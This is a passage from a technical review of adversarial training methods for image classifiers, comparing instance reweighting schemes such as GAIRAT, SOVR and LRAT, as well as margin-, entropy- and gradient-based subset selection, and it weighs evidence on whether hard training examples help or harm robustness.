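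They, like Holtz and colleagues, also link the weakness to GAIRAT's step count, which depends on the attack path. An unreliable score may well worsen the problem, but it cannot fully explain it. MAIL's score does not depend on the path, yet MAIL produced even smaller average margins than GAIRAT, and its accuracy also fell when the one-vs-the-rest study multiplied the logits inside PGD.

### A different loss for hard examples

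The same study concludes that weighting the cross-entropy is a poor way to enlarge small margins. It proposes the one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}}=\log\big(1+e^{-z_y}\big)+\sum_{k\ne y}\log\big(1+e^{z_k}\big)$$

The argument for this loss uses a simplified problem in which training moves the logits of one example directly, starting from zero. With C classes and a weight w on the loss, the margins after a long training time t are approximately

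$$m_{\mathrm{CE}}\approx\log(Cwt),\qquad m_{\mathrm{OVR}}\approx 2\log(wt)$$

Multiplying the weight on the cross-entropy by ten adds only about 2.3 to the margin, however long training lasts. The one-vs-the-rest loss eventually produces a margin twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights, because its gradient shrinks more slowly. In a two-class problem with logits of 2 and −2, the margin is 4, and the gradient with respect to each logit has size 0.018 for cross-entropy and 0.119 for the one-vs-the-rest loss. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where none of the simplifying assumptions hold exactly, the average margin was 1.87 times as large with the one-vs-the-rest loss as with cross-entropy.

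The full method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), uses this loss only for the images with the smallest logit margins, which make up 40% of each batch on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. Applying it to more images enlarged the training margins further, but it also lowered AutoAttack accuracy and widened the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets, so larger training margins alone do not guarantee better robustness.

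The table gives AutoAttack accuracy over three runs. TSOVR replaces the ordinary loss in TRADES with SOVR, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, larger network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| MAIL-AT | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| SOVR | 49.4 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 24.3 |
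| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| TSOVR | 49.8 | 53.3 | 49.9 | 24.6 |

SOVR beats plain adversarial training on all four tests, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, it does slightly worse than plain adversarial training under PGD (50.9% against 52.5%) but better under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL show the opposite pattern. SOVR's advantage also holds in stronger training setups. With a million synthetic training images, it reached 60.9%, against 59.3% for plain adversarial training and 60.1% for TRADES.

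MAIL-AT does worse here than in its own paper, which reported 44.22% on CIFAR-10. The training schedules differ, and the one-vs-the-rest paper gives MAIL's β as 0.5 instead of −0.5, which may be a misprint or a real change. The size of MAIL-AT's deficit is therefore uncertain, but both papers place the method below plain adversarial training.

### Local Reweighting

In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) attribute GAIRAT's weakness against stronger attacks to its neglect of examples that look safe. In their GAIRAT model, about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. They argue that safety depends on the attack, so an image that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable to CW. When they ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability, the 10,000 most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW.

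When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT with CW instead of PGD, it still did worse against CW, so a mismatch between the training and test attacks cannot fully explain its weakness. They conclude that its weight function works only for PGD.

Their alternative, LRAT (locally reweighted adversarial training), perturbs each image with both PGD and CW and weights the two versions separately. The loss for one image is

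$$\sum_{j}\omega_j\,\ell(\tilde x_j,y)+\max\Big(0,\;c-\sum_j\omega_j\Big)\,\ell(x,y),\qquad \omega_j=2\sqrt{1-V_j}$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is the version from attack j. The score V is the labelled class's probability for the PGD version and the probability margin for the CW version. The second term gives an image some weight at its original input if the weights on its perturbed versions add up to less than c. Gao and colleagues then rescale the weights to average one over the batch.

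These weights are much more even than GAIRAT's. A PGD version with a labelled-class probability of 0.1 gets only three times the weight of one with a probability of 0.9. The minimum, c = 0.1, rarely matters because it takes effect only when the labelled-class probability is above 0.999 after the PGD attack. Surprisingly, adding it still raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.80% to 48.60%.

Under AutoAttack, LRAT avoids the accuracy loss that GAIRAT causes but does not improve on equal weights. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.60% for LRAT, 48.57% for plain adversarial training and 32.57% for GAIRAT. LRAT was 0.1 points behind plain adversarial training on the larger network and 0.2 points behind on SVHN. Adding local weights to TRADES changed its AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.1 points on both networks. LRAT did gain 1.9 points against PGD and 0.8 against CW on ResNet-18, but it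 trains on both attacks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain under AutoAttack is minor and recommend training with several different attacks.

### Later margin methods

VIR, which combines low confidence with the change in prediction under attack, also aims to keep the PGD gain without losing accuracy elsewhere. Fakorede and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL reduce the influence of less vulnerable examples too far. Their AutoAttack results, averaged over four runs, differ sharply between the two versions of VIR:

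| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, larger network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.92 | 51.90 | 45.94 | 24.75 | 18.06 |
| VIR-AT | 48.21 | 51.94 | 45.91 | 24.73 | 18.42 |
| TRADES | 48.32 | 53.09 | 45.64 | 24.83 | 16.81 |
| VIR-TRADES | 51.03 | 54.55 | 50.06 | 26.25 | 18.68 |

Against stronger attacks, VIR-AT performs about as well as plain adversarial training on every dataset, although it gains 4.8 points against PGD on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. VIR-TRADES gains 1.4 to 4.4 points over TRADES.

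Part of that gain may come from a stronger penalty rather than from unequal weights. VIR-TRADES gives the TRADES penalty a coefficient of 5, and its unrescaled weights are at least 1.6, so the penalty's effective strength is at least 8 for every image after the burn-in period. The unweighted TRADES baseline used 4 on the smaller network and 6 on the larger one. A stronger penalty usually raises robustness and lowers standard accuracy, and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 did fall from 83.56% to 82.03% on the smaller network. A TRADES baseline with an equally strong penalty would show how much the unequal weights contribute.

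Fakorede and colleagues also tested the two parts of the weight separately. Adding only the confidence part to plain adversarial training raised PGD accuracy from 51.58% to 54.50% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.92% to 45.48%, a milder form of GAIRAT's failure. Adding only the change in prediction left both accuracies almost unchanged. Using both parts gave 56.42% against PGD and 48.21% against AutoAttack, so requiring both signs of vulnerability avoids the damage from emphasising low confidence alone.

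Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, leave the weights on the cross-entropy equal and instead reward the model for a larger gap between the labelled class and all the others:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k}\big(p_y(x')-p_k(x')\big)^2}$$

The reward applies only when the model still classifies the perturbed input x′ correctly, because on a misclassified input the model could increase the gap by making the labelled class even less likely. The method therefore puts extra pressure on correctly classified examples, many of which GAIRAT and MAIL give very little weight. Adding this term to plain adversarial training or TRADES reportedly improves accuracy against both CW and AutoAttack.

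### Standing in 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, compare a new method, RAAT, with eleven others on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Their AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10 include:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 37.70 |
| MAIL-AT | 39.60 |
| EWAT | 48.20 |
| SOVR | 49.40 |
| AWP | 50.09 |
| ReBAT | 50.72 |
| RAAT | 51.65 |

EWAT gives more weight to uncertain predictions but never reduces an example's weight below one. AWP perturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training, and ReBAT averages the parameters over the course of training. This version of RAAT builds on ReBAT.

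The figures for GAIRAT, MAIL, EWAT and SOVR match those in the 2022 one-vs-the-rest study, so the low scores of GAIRAT and MAIL are not new evidence. The table includes only the weaker version of MAIL. MAIL-TRADES reached 50.60% in its own paper, and VIR-TRADES reached 51.03%. Both scores would be close to the top of the table, although they come from a slightly different network and other training settings. Scores can vary widely between setups. For CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* lists MAIL at 22.44% in one table and 16.70% in another, with figures from different earlier papers.

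RAAT takes the opposite approach to margin weighting and uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang, Ye and colleagues identified correctly classified training images that an attack could break with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual 8/255. Reducing the perturbation on these images to that level, or removing it, hardly changed the model's robustness. The same reduction on the other correctly classified images greatly lowered robustness. They infer that neither the weights nor the perturbation sizes of boundary images matter much for robustness. The experiment supports this only for perturbation sizes, because it did not vary the weights. The cutoff also excludes many images that an attack with the full budget could still break.

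## Selecting a subset of examples by margin or by gradient

Researchers can also use a score to choose which examples to attack, or which to keep in the training set. In the most direct comparison, attacking images with small margins gave much higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than attacking images whose gradients align with the batch average. That experiment was small and used only PGD. *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) tested with AutoAttack and found that attacking a random subset works about as well as attacking the hardest images.

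### Attacking a quarter of each batch

Ye and colleagues attack 25% of each batch with ten-step PGD, choosing the images by either inverse margin or gradient alignment. The gradient rule never picks images with negative alignment, and both rules score the unperturbed inputs. With S as the selected images and B as the batch size, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

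The second sum keeps every image in training. The results, in percent, are:

| Images attacked | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 40-step PGD | MNIST, standard | MNIST, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 | 98.98 | 0.00 |
| Random 25% | 71.28 | 30.23 | 97.37 | 88.98 |
| 25% by gradient alignment | 73.48 | 32.19 | 98.26 | 90.77 |
| 25% by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 | 98.11 | 91.25 |
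| All | 78.73 | 38.02 | 97.78 | 91.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the margin rule beats the gradient rule by 8.1 points and full adversarial training by 2.2 points. The gradient rule is only 2.0 points better than random choice. On MNIST, the two rules differ by half a point.

The weak result for alignment is not surprising. High alignment means that an image's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the batch gradient, but it doesn't indicate whether attacking the image would change the image's gradient.

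The experiment also provides no evidence about GraNd, EL2N or other scores based on gradient norms, because alignment depends on the direction of gradients rather than their size.

### Problems with the comparison

The paper lists AutoAttack in its experimental setup but reports only PGD results. This is a serious gap, because GAIRAT and MAIL-AT also beat plain adversarial training under PGD but lost to it under AutoAttack. The margin rule emphasises images near the boundary, so its advantage could disappear in the same way. The paper gives one result per method, without error bars. It uses only the original labels, so it does not test how label noise affects either rule.

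The baselines are also weak. Full adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 38.02% here, while Wang and colleagues measured 48.91% for the same architecture against 100-step PGD. The network with no adversarial training kept 11.55% on CIFAR-10. Such networks usually keep almost nothing at this budget, which suggests that the test attack was not very strong. Random selection had lower standard accuracy than full adversarial training, whereas Losch and colleagues found that attacking less than half the images raises standard accuracy. Ye and colleagues do not state whether their random baseline includes the loss on unperturbed images. If it doesn't, some of the margin rule's advantage over randomselection comes from that loss.

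Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes with selection and 255.62 minutes without. This is a 22% reduction, not the nearly twofold reduction the paper claims. Selection should save much more. By the earlier estimate, full adversarial training needs 33 units of computation per image, 30 of them for the attack. Attacking only a quarter of the images lowers the average to 11.25 units, about a third as much, with 7.5 for the attack, 0.75 for the adversarial loss and 3 for the unperturbed loss. The measured training time fell only to 78%, so the implementation lost most of the theoretical saving.

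### Entropy and random choice

Losch and colleagues choose the images to attack before adversarial training begins and never attack the others. They rank images by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

The entropy of the network's predictions is averaged over snapshots from an ordinary training run. Entropy is high when the network is undecided and low when it is confident, whether or not it is right. Like the inverse margin, entropy therefore scores a confidently misclassified image about the same as one that is safely correct.

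The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the highest-entropy images were attacked first. The perturbation budget was 0.5 in Euclidean norm, so the figures are not comparable with those for a budget of 8/255.

| Images attacked | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| 10,000 | 91.2 | 59.1 |
| 25,000 | 89.4 | 66.3 |
| All 50,000 | 89.2 | 69.0 |

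Losch and colleagues found that attacking only half the images came within three points of full adversarial training. Attacking the lowest-entropy images first gave much lower robust accuracy, but random subsets did about as well as the highest-entropy ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They conclude that closeness to the decision boundary plays a minor role and suggest that variety in the attacked images matters more.

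This conflicts with Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which margin selection beat random choice by ten points. The methods differ, since Ye and colleagues select examples again in every batch using the current network, and an up-to-date margin may be more useful than an old entropy score. But Losch and colleagues used AutoAttack both to decide when to stop training and, on separate images, for the final test. They also repeated the random baseline. Their result therefore deserves more weight until someone tests the margin rule in the same way.

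Attacking only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images, with a pixel budget of 8/255, also left the network with 0% robust accuracy. Attacking random or easy subsets of the same size did not cause this collapse. Losch and colleagues compare it to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness seen in training with one-step attacks. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

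They also compared entropy with Variance of Gradients, the difficulty score based on how an image's pixel gradients change during training. On CIFAR-100, attacking the top 5,000 images gave 21.0% robust accuracy with entropy and 21.9% with Variance of Gradients. With 25,000 images, the figures were 38.0% and 38.8%. A third score, signed variance, gave 22.3% with 5,000 images and 38.1% with 25,000. Entropy, which uses outputs, and Variance of Gradients differed by less than one point at both sizes, whereas margin and alignment differed by eight points.

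Attacking a subset works because robustness spreads to images that are never attacked. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10 during training, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with almost zero without adversarial training. Attacking only the cars gave 17.1%. Attacking cats even made trucks more robust than attacking cars did, so visual similarity alone does not explain the spread.

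How heavily the attacked images are weighted can matter as much as which images are attacked. In one experiment, Losch and colleagues attacked images from only 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then trained a new final classifier for CIFAR-10 on the network's features. Weighting the attacked images more heavily, to make up for their small number, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%. Ye and colleagues' loss makes a similar correction by averaging its adversarial part over only the selected images.

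### Looking beyond the original input

In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) object that margin, entropy, loss and gradient scores all describe the network at a single point. They prove that a classifier can give an image an arbitrarily large margin and arbitrarily small loss while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not that trained networks often behave this way.

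Their score compares the logits of an image with those of an altered version, T(x), made by random flips, shifts, crops and erased patches:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|z(x)-z(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta}$$

The small constant η prevents division by zero. The method attacks the highest-scoring 20% to 30% of each batch and trains on the rest unperturbed. Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to or better than that of other adversarial training methods, with less training time.

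They also prove that the score never exceeds the steepest rate of change in a neighbourhood that contains both versions. However, flipping an image or erasing part of it changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so this neighbourhood is much larger than the one an attacker can search. A high score therefore need not mean that the network is unstable within the attack budget.

### Matching the gradient of the full training set

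The methods so far keep every image in training. Adversarial coreset selection instead trains on a subset and ignores the rest until the next selection. Dolatabadi and colleagues look for a subset S of the full training set V, with a weight $\gamma_j$ for each member, that minimises

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,g_j\Big\|$$

where $g_i$ is the parameter gradient at the perturbed input. An early version of the method appeared in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021).

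The subset whose weighted gradients best match the full sum can differ from the subset with the longest gradients. Suppose three images have gradients (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 1). The two longest gradients have no second component, so any weighted sum of them has an error of at least 1. Giving the first image a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 1 reproduces the full sum exactly.

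Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so Dolatabadi and colleagues use two existing approximations. GradMatch repeatedly adds the candidate whose gradient best matches the remaining error, then recalculates the weights. CRAIG picks representative images so that every image's gradient is close to a representative's, and weights each representative by the number of images it stands for. To save time, both use only last-layer gradients and can select whole batches instead of single images. Training starts with several epochs on the full dataset.

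For a convex loss, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that after T steps

$$L_{\text{best}}-L_{\min}\;\le\;\Delta\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\bar\Gamma\Big)$$

$L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest adversarial loss on the full training set reached at any step, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest possible loss, and $\bar\Gamma$ is the gradient error averaged over the steps. The constant Δ bounds how far the parameters can be from the best ones, and σ bounds the size of the gradients. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second stays unless the subset matches the full gradient well. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results. The theorem also treats full adversarial training as the target, so a subset that matched the full gradient perfectly would only reproduce full adversarial training.

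The table compares GradMatch on half of CIFAR-10 with training on all of it. Robust accuracy is against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Network and objective | Data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | Half | 80.67 | 45.23 | 148 |
| ResNet-18, plain | All | 83.14 | 41.39 | 293 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Half | 83.07 | 41.52 | 179 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | All | 85.41 | 44.19 | 344 |
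| WRN-28-10, plain | Half | 83.47 | 42.16 | 1,364 |
| WRN-28-10, plain | All | 86.25 | 45.49 | 2,713 |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | Half | 84.54 | 47.83 | 1,032 |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | All | 86.75 | 45.08 | 2,060 |

Training takes about half as long, and standard accuracy falls by two to three points. Robust accuracy rises in two cases and falls in the other two.

Robust overfitting probably explains part of this inconsistency. When Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of epochs for plain adversarial training of the larger network, training on the full dataset reached 48.86% robust accuracy in 1,024 minutes. This was faster and more robust than GradMatch with the original number of epochs. Adding GradMatch to the shorter schedule cut the time to 523 minutes, with 48.98% robust accuracy. Coreset selection can therefore save time without reducing robustness, but early stopping is worth trying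 first.

In a separate test with TRADES, gradient matching gave a lower robust error than random selection at every subset size. This is stronger evidence for selecting by gradient direction than Ye and colleagues' alignment rule provides. The alignment rule scores each image separately and can pick many with the same gradient, whereas matching is meant to find a combination that represents the whole dataset.

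### Keeping the easiest images

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, select by gradient size, but they keep the images with the smallest gradients. Their score is the average input-gradient norm (AIGN) over N epochs of training:

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x \ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),y\big)\big\|_2$$

AIGN is an average that includes the epochs before the network became confident, so the images with a low AIGN are mostly those the network learned early. EasyCore, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, trains one network to compute the scores, keeps a fixed share of images with the lowest AIGN, and trains a new network on only those images. Ramesh and colleagues treat the ranking as a property of the dataset, so the scores from one run can be used for several architectures.

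One experiment compared EasyCore with a uniform random subset and with gradient matching, using TRADES on a ResNet-18. The gradient-matching version used CRAIG and selected a new subset every 20 epochs. All figures are robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Data kept | CIFAR-10, EasyCore | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, matching | CIFAR-100, EasyCore | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, matching |
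|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.41 | 23.83 | 30.74 | 11.94 | 7.04 | 7.81 |
| 20% | 38.71 | 36.27 | 40.26 | 19.90 | 14.05 | 12.66 |
| 40% | 44.50 | 42.46 | 44.24 | 23.52 | 19.15 | 15.70 |
| 60% | 48.01 | 46.27 | 45.98 | 25.53 | 22.40 | 17.51 |

EasyCore beats the uniform subset in every row. The largest gap is 5.9 points, on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the data. Standard accuracy is also higher there, at 39.12% against 34.72%. Gradient matching wins on CIFAR-10 when the subset is small but does far worse on CIFAR-100. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to hard images, which can return to the subset each time the method reselects it.

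The comparison probably understates how well gradient matching performs. Ramesh and colleagues disabled its initial epochs on the full dataset because EasyCore has no such phase, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that a longer initial phase generally helps. Without this phase, gradient matching did worse than even the uniform subset in four of the eight cases. However, it took about twice as long to train as EasyCore with 5% of the data and 8% longer with 60%, excluding the preparation that each method needs.

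EasyCore also does worse than uniform selection in some tests. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training on 40% of the data gave 51.66% with EasyCore and 52.76% with a uniform subset. In ordinary training on 20% of CIFAR-10, EasyCore gave 51.71% robust accuracy, compared with 54.53% for uniform selection, and its standard accuracy was seven points lower. The attack in that test had a budget of only 0.8/255, so the result provides little evidence about robustness at the usual budget.

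None of these results includes AutoAttack. Ramesh and colleagues also did not test a margin score, so EasyCore shows that small input gradients can identify a useful subset but does not show that they do so better than large margins would.

### Why one method attacks boundary images and another keeps easy ones

Ye and colleagues favour images near the boundary, while EasyCore, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, discards many of them. The two choices are compatible because Ye and colleagues only select which images to attack and keep the rest in training, whereas EasyCore selects which images the network sees at all.

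Attacking an image is worthwhile if the perturbed version trains the network differently from the original. In the earlier two-class linear model, where an attack lowers every margin by 1, the attack increases an image's gradient factor by

$$\sigma(1-m)-\sigma(-m)$$

The increase is largest at a margin of 0.5, just on the correct side of the boundary, and tiny for both safe images and confident errors. If only a limited number of attacks can be run, this is a good reason to run them on images near the boundary, provided that the safe images remain in training.

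A safe image has a small gradient only because the network has already learned from it and from similar images. Removing most of these images forces the network to learn each class from the unusual ones that remain. Ramesh and colleagues also argue that hard images make the decision boundary more curved, and Lee and colleagues found that pruning hard images improved robustness in adversarial training.

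If typical images matter most when data is scarce, EasyCore's advantage should shrink as the subset grows. It does on CIFAR-10, where its lead over uniform selection falls from 4.6 points with 5% of the data to 1.7 points with 60%. On CIFAR-100, the lead peaks at 20% of the data and then falls to 3.1 points.

Dolatabadi and colleagues used GradMatch to select half of CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, then compared training on that half alone with training that also included the other half, unperturbed. Adding the unperturbed images raised standard accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%, averaged over five runs, so keeping every image is not always better for robustness. The added images made up half of the training loss, and giving the attacked images more weight might recover some of the lost robustness.

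## Whether hard, correctly labelled examples help or harm robustness

EasyCore discards hard images, whereas GAIRAT gives them most of the weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* treats easily attacked examples as scarce information about where the decision boundary should be. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit hard examples only by memorising their labels, which makes the network less robust on new images. The experiments mostly support Lee and colleagues on images that the network keeps misclassifying, but there is much less evidence about images that it classifies correctly by a small margin.

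### The case for more weight

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who developed GAIRAT, first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weights and recorded how many PGD steps it took to make the network misclassify each training image. The number of guarded images, which the attack rarely breaks, jumped when the learning rate dropped at epoch 30 and kept growing. They argue that these images reinforce what the network has already learned, while the few that attacks still break have little influence on training, and that this imbalance causes robust overfitting.

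They tested the idea by switching on GAIRAT's weights at epoch 31. Robust error was higher on the training images and lower on the test images than with equal weights, as expected if the network overfitted less. In their results for a larger network, however, the weights made little difference to the fall in robust accuracy late in training. PGD+ is the stronger of the two attacks.

| Method | 20-step PGD, best epoch | 20-step PGD, last epoch | PGD+, best epoch | PGD+, last epoch |
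|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.96 | 46.73 | 51.28 | 46.08 |
| GAIRAT | 57.81 | 53.76 | 55.61 | 50.32 |

GAIRAT reduces the fall from 5.2 points to 4.1 under 20-step PGD, but not under PGD+, where the fall is 5.2 points without it and 5.3 with it. GAIRAT mainly raises accuracy throughout, but that gain disappears under AutoAttack.

### When the network fits the hard examples

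Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion about the cause in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack across training and tracked ten groups from hardest to easiest. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while the robust test error rose.

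They also trained networks on only 10,000 images each. Networks trained adversarially on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, those trained on random images showed some, and adversarial training failed on the hardest images. Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave reasonable test accuracy, so the failure is specific to adversarial training.

Lee and colleagues saw the same timing. In their adversarially trained network, robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 training images began to rise when the learning rate dropped, just as robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) reports almost no robust overfitting when training uses only the higher-quality half of the data, but removing images at random does not prevent overfitting.

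Zhang, Zhu and colleagues justify GAIRAT's weights by comparing the method to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers. When such a classifier can separate its training data under attack, adversarial training converges to the solution with the largest margin, which only the hardest examples determine. But in their model, training on data whose two classes lie closer together gives a higher robust test error, and the difference grows with the perturbation budget. An example can therefore strongly influence the boundary without being a good guide to where it should be.

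An experiment in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) seems to favour GAIRAT. Leaving out examples with small losses eliminated robust overfitting, while leaving out those with large losses did not. The overfitting came mainly from examples whose losses became small only after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues explain that the network has become more robust by then, so attacks on these examples are too weak for it to learn from.

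The two sets of results may describe the same process. If an example's loss becomes small only late in training, the network probably had difficulty fitting it earlier and has now memorised it. Yu and colleagues' rule drops an example once its loss falls below a threshold, so it also prevents the network from fully memorising hard examples. On this reading, giving low weights to well-fitted examples can reduce overfitting, but that is no reason to give extra weight to examples the network has yet to fit.

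### How an attack widens the gradient gap

Lee and colleagues' theorem concerns a linear classifier with two classes and two correctly classified examples, a hard one with margin $d_1$ and an easy one with a larger margin $d_2$. If both inputs have about the same length, the difference between their gradient norms is proportional to

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\sigma\big(-(d_1-\varepsilon)\big)-\sigma\big(-(d_2-\varepsilon)\big)$$

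where σ is the logistic function and the attack lowers each margin by ε. They prove that $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is larger than $\Delta(0)$ whenever ε is positive and less than $(d_1+d_2)/2$. The reason is that the logistic function is steepest at the boundary, so the same reduction in margin changes the hard example's gradient more.

For example, with margins of 0.5 and 3 and a budget of 0.4, the gradient factors are:

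| Input | Hard example | Easy example | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.378 | 0.047 | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| Perturbed | 0.475 | 0.069 | 0.41 | 6.9 |

The difference grows from 0.33 to 0.41, but the ratio falls, so the attack slightly reduces the hard example's share of the total gradient in this case. Lee and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 are better evidence that hard images gain influence, since the attack barely changed the scores of easy images there.

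The theorem also doesn't show whether that influence is good or bad. A longer gradient could mean that the network has more to learn from the example, as is assumed in the case for GAIRAT, or that the example moves the network's weights in an unhelpful direction.

### A model with a memorisation feature

To argue that the influence is harmful, Lee and colleagues use a second model with three kinds of features. The label y is +1 or −1, the attack can shift any feature by up to ε, and $\beta\eta<\varepsilon<\eta$. Each feature is either zero or normally distributed with variance 1 around the mean shown here:

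| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation | 0 | ηy | βηy |

An attack can reverse the average signal of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. The memorisation feature represents details that identify a particular training image. It withstands attacks during training, but on new images it is as fragile as a non-robust feature.

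Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the non-robust features zero weight and weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the memorisation feature gets a quarter of the robust feature's weight. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard examples in this setting lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test examples. Adding them raises standard accuracy on hard examples but lowers it on normal ones.

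The model's conclusion is largely built into its assumptions, because its hard examples have no robust feature for the network to learn from. The model also predicts that adding hard examples harms normal ones only if the classifier has a nonzero bias b, a constant added to its score. With η = 1, ε = 0.5 and b = 0.2, adding 10,000 hard examples to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal examples only from 68.80% to 68.78%.

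Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by training one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and another without them. Robust accuracy on those images reached up to 100% for the network trained with them and was 0% for the other. For the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy was high even when the network had not trained on them. This is strong evidence that the network memorises the hardest images, though they were also selected for being hard to classify correctly. The experiment does not show that these images lack robust features altogether, because a feature too weak to survive the full perturbation budget would give the same result.

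It also reveals a gap in the theory. If a network that never trained on such images already has 0% robust accuracy on them, training on them cannot lower it. Any overall gain from removing them must come from other test images, for which the theoretical model predicts only a tiny effect.

### Removing hard images and training on them alone

In these experiments, Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the network misclassified each image during training, not by a gradient or a margin. This measure also selects different images from those in the gradient theorem, which covers only correctly classified examples.

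They removed 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), an attack designed for efficient and reliable evaluation:

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.5. Robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the images were removed, then started to fall. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255.

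Pruning may help partly by removing more images from the classes that are hardest to defend, because the hardest images are concentrated in a few classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of images overall raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes pruning less effective, but the result could also mean that part of the benefit came from the change in class balance.

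They also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images:

| Perturbation budget | Easiest, standard | Easiest, robust | Hardest, standard | Hardest, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.46 | – | 77.60 | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66 | 62.00 | 45.47 | 22.54 |
| 4/255 | 69.65 | 51.51 | 32.17 | 9.04 |
| 8/255 | 61.63 | 39.56 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

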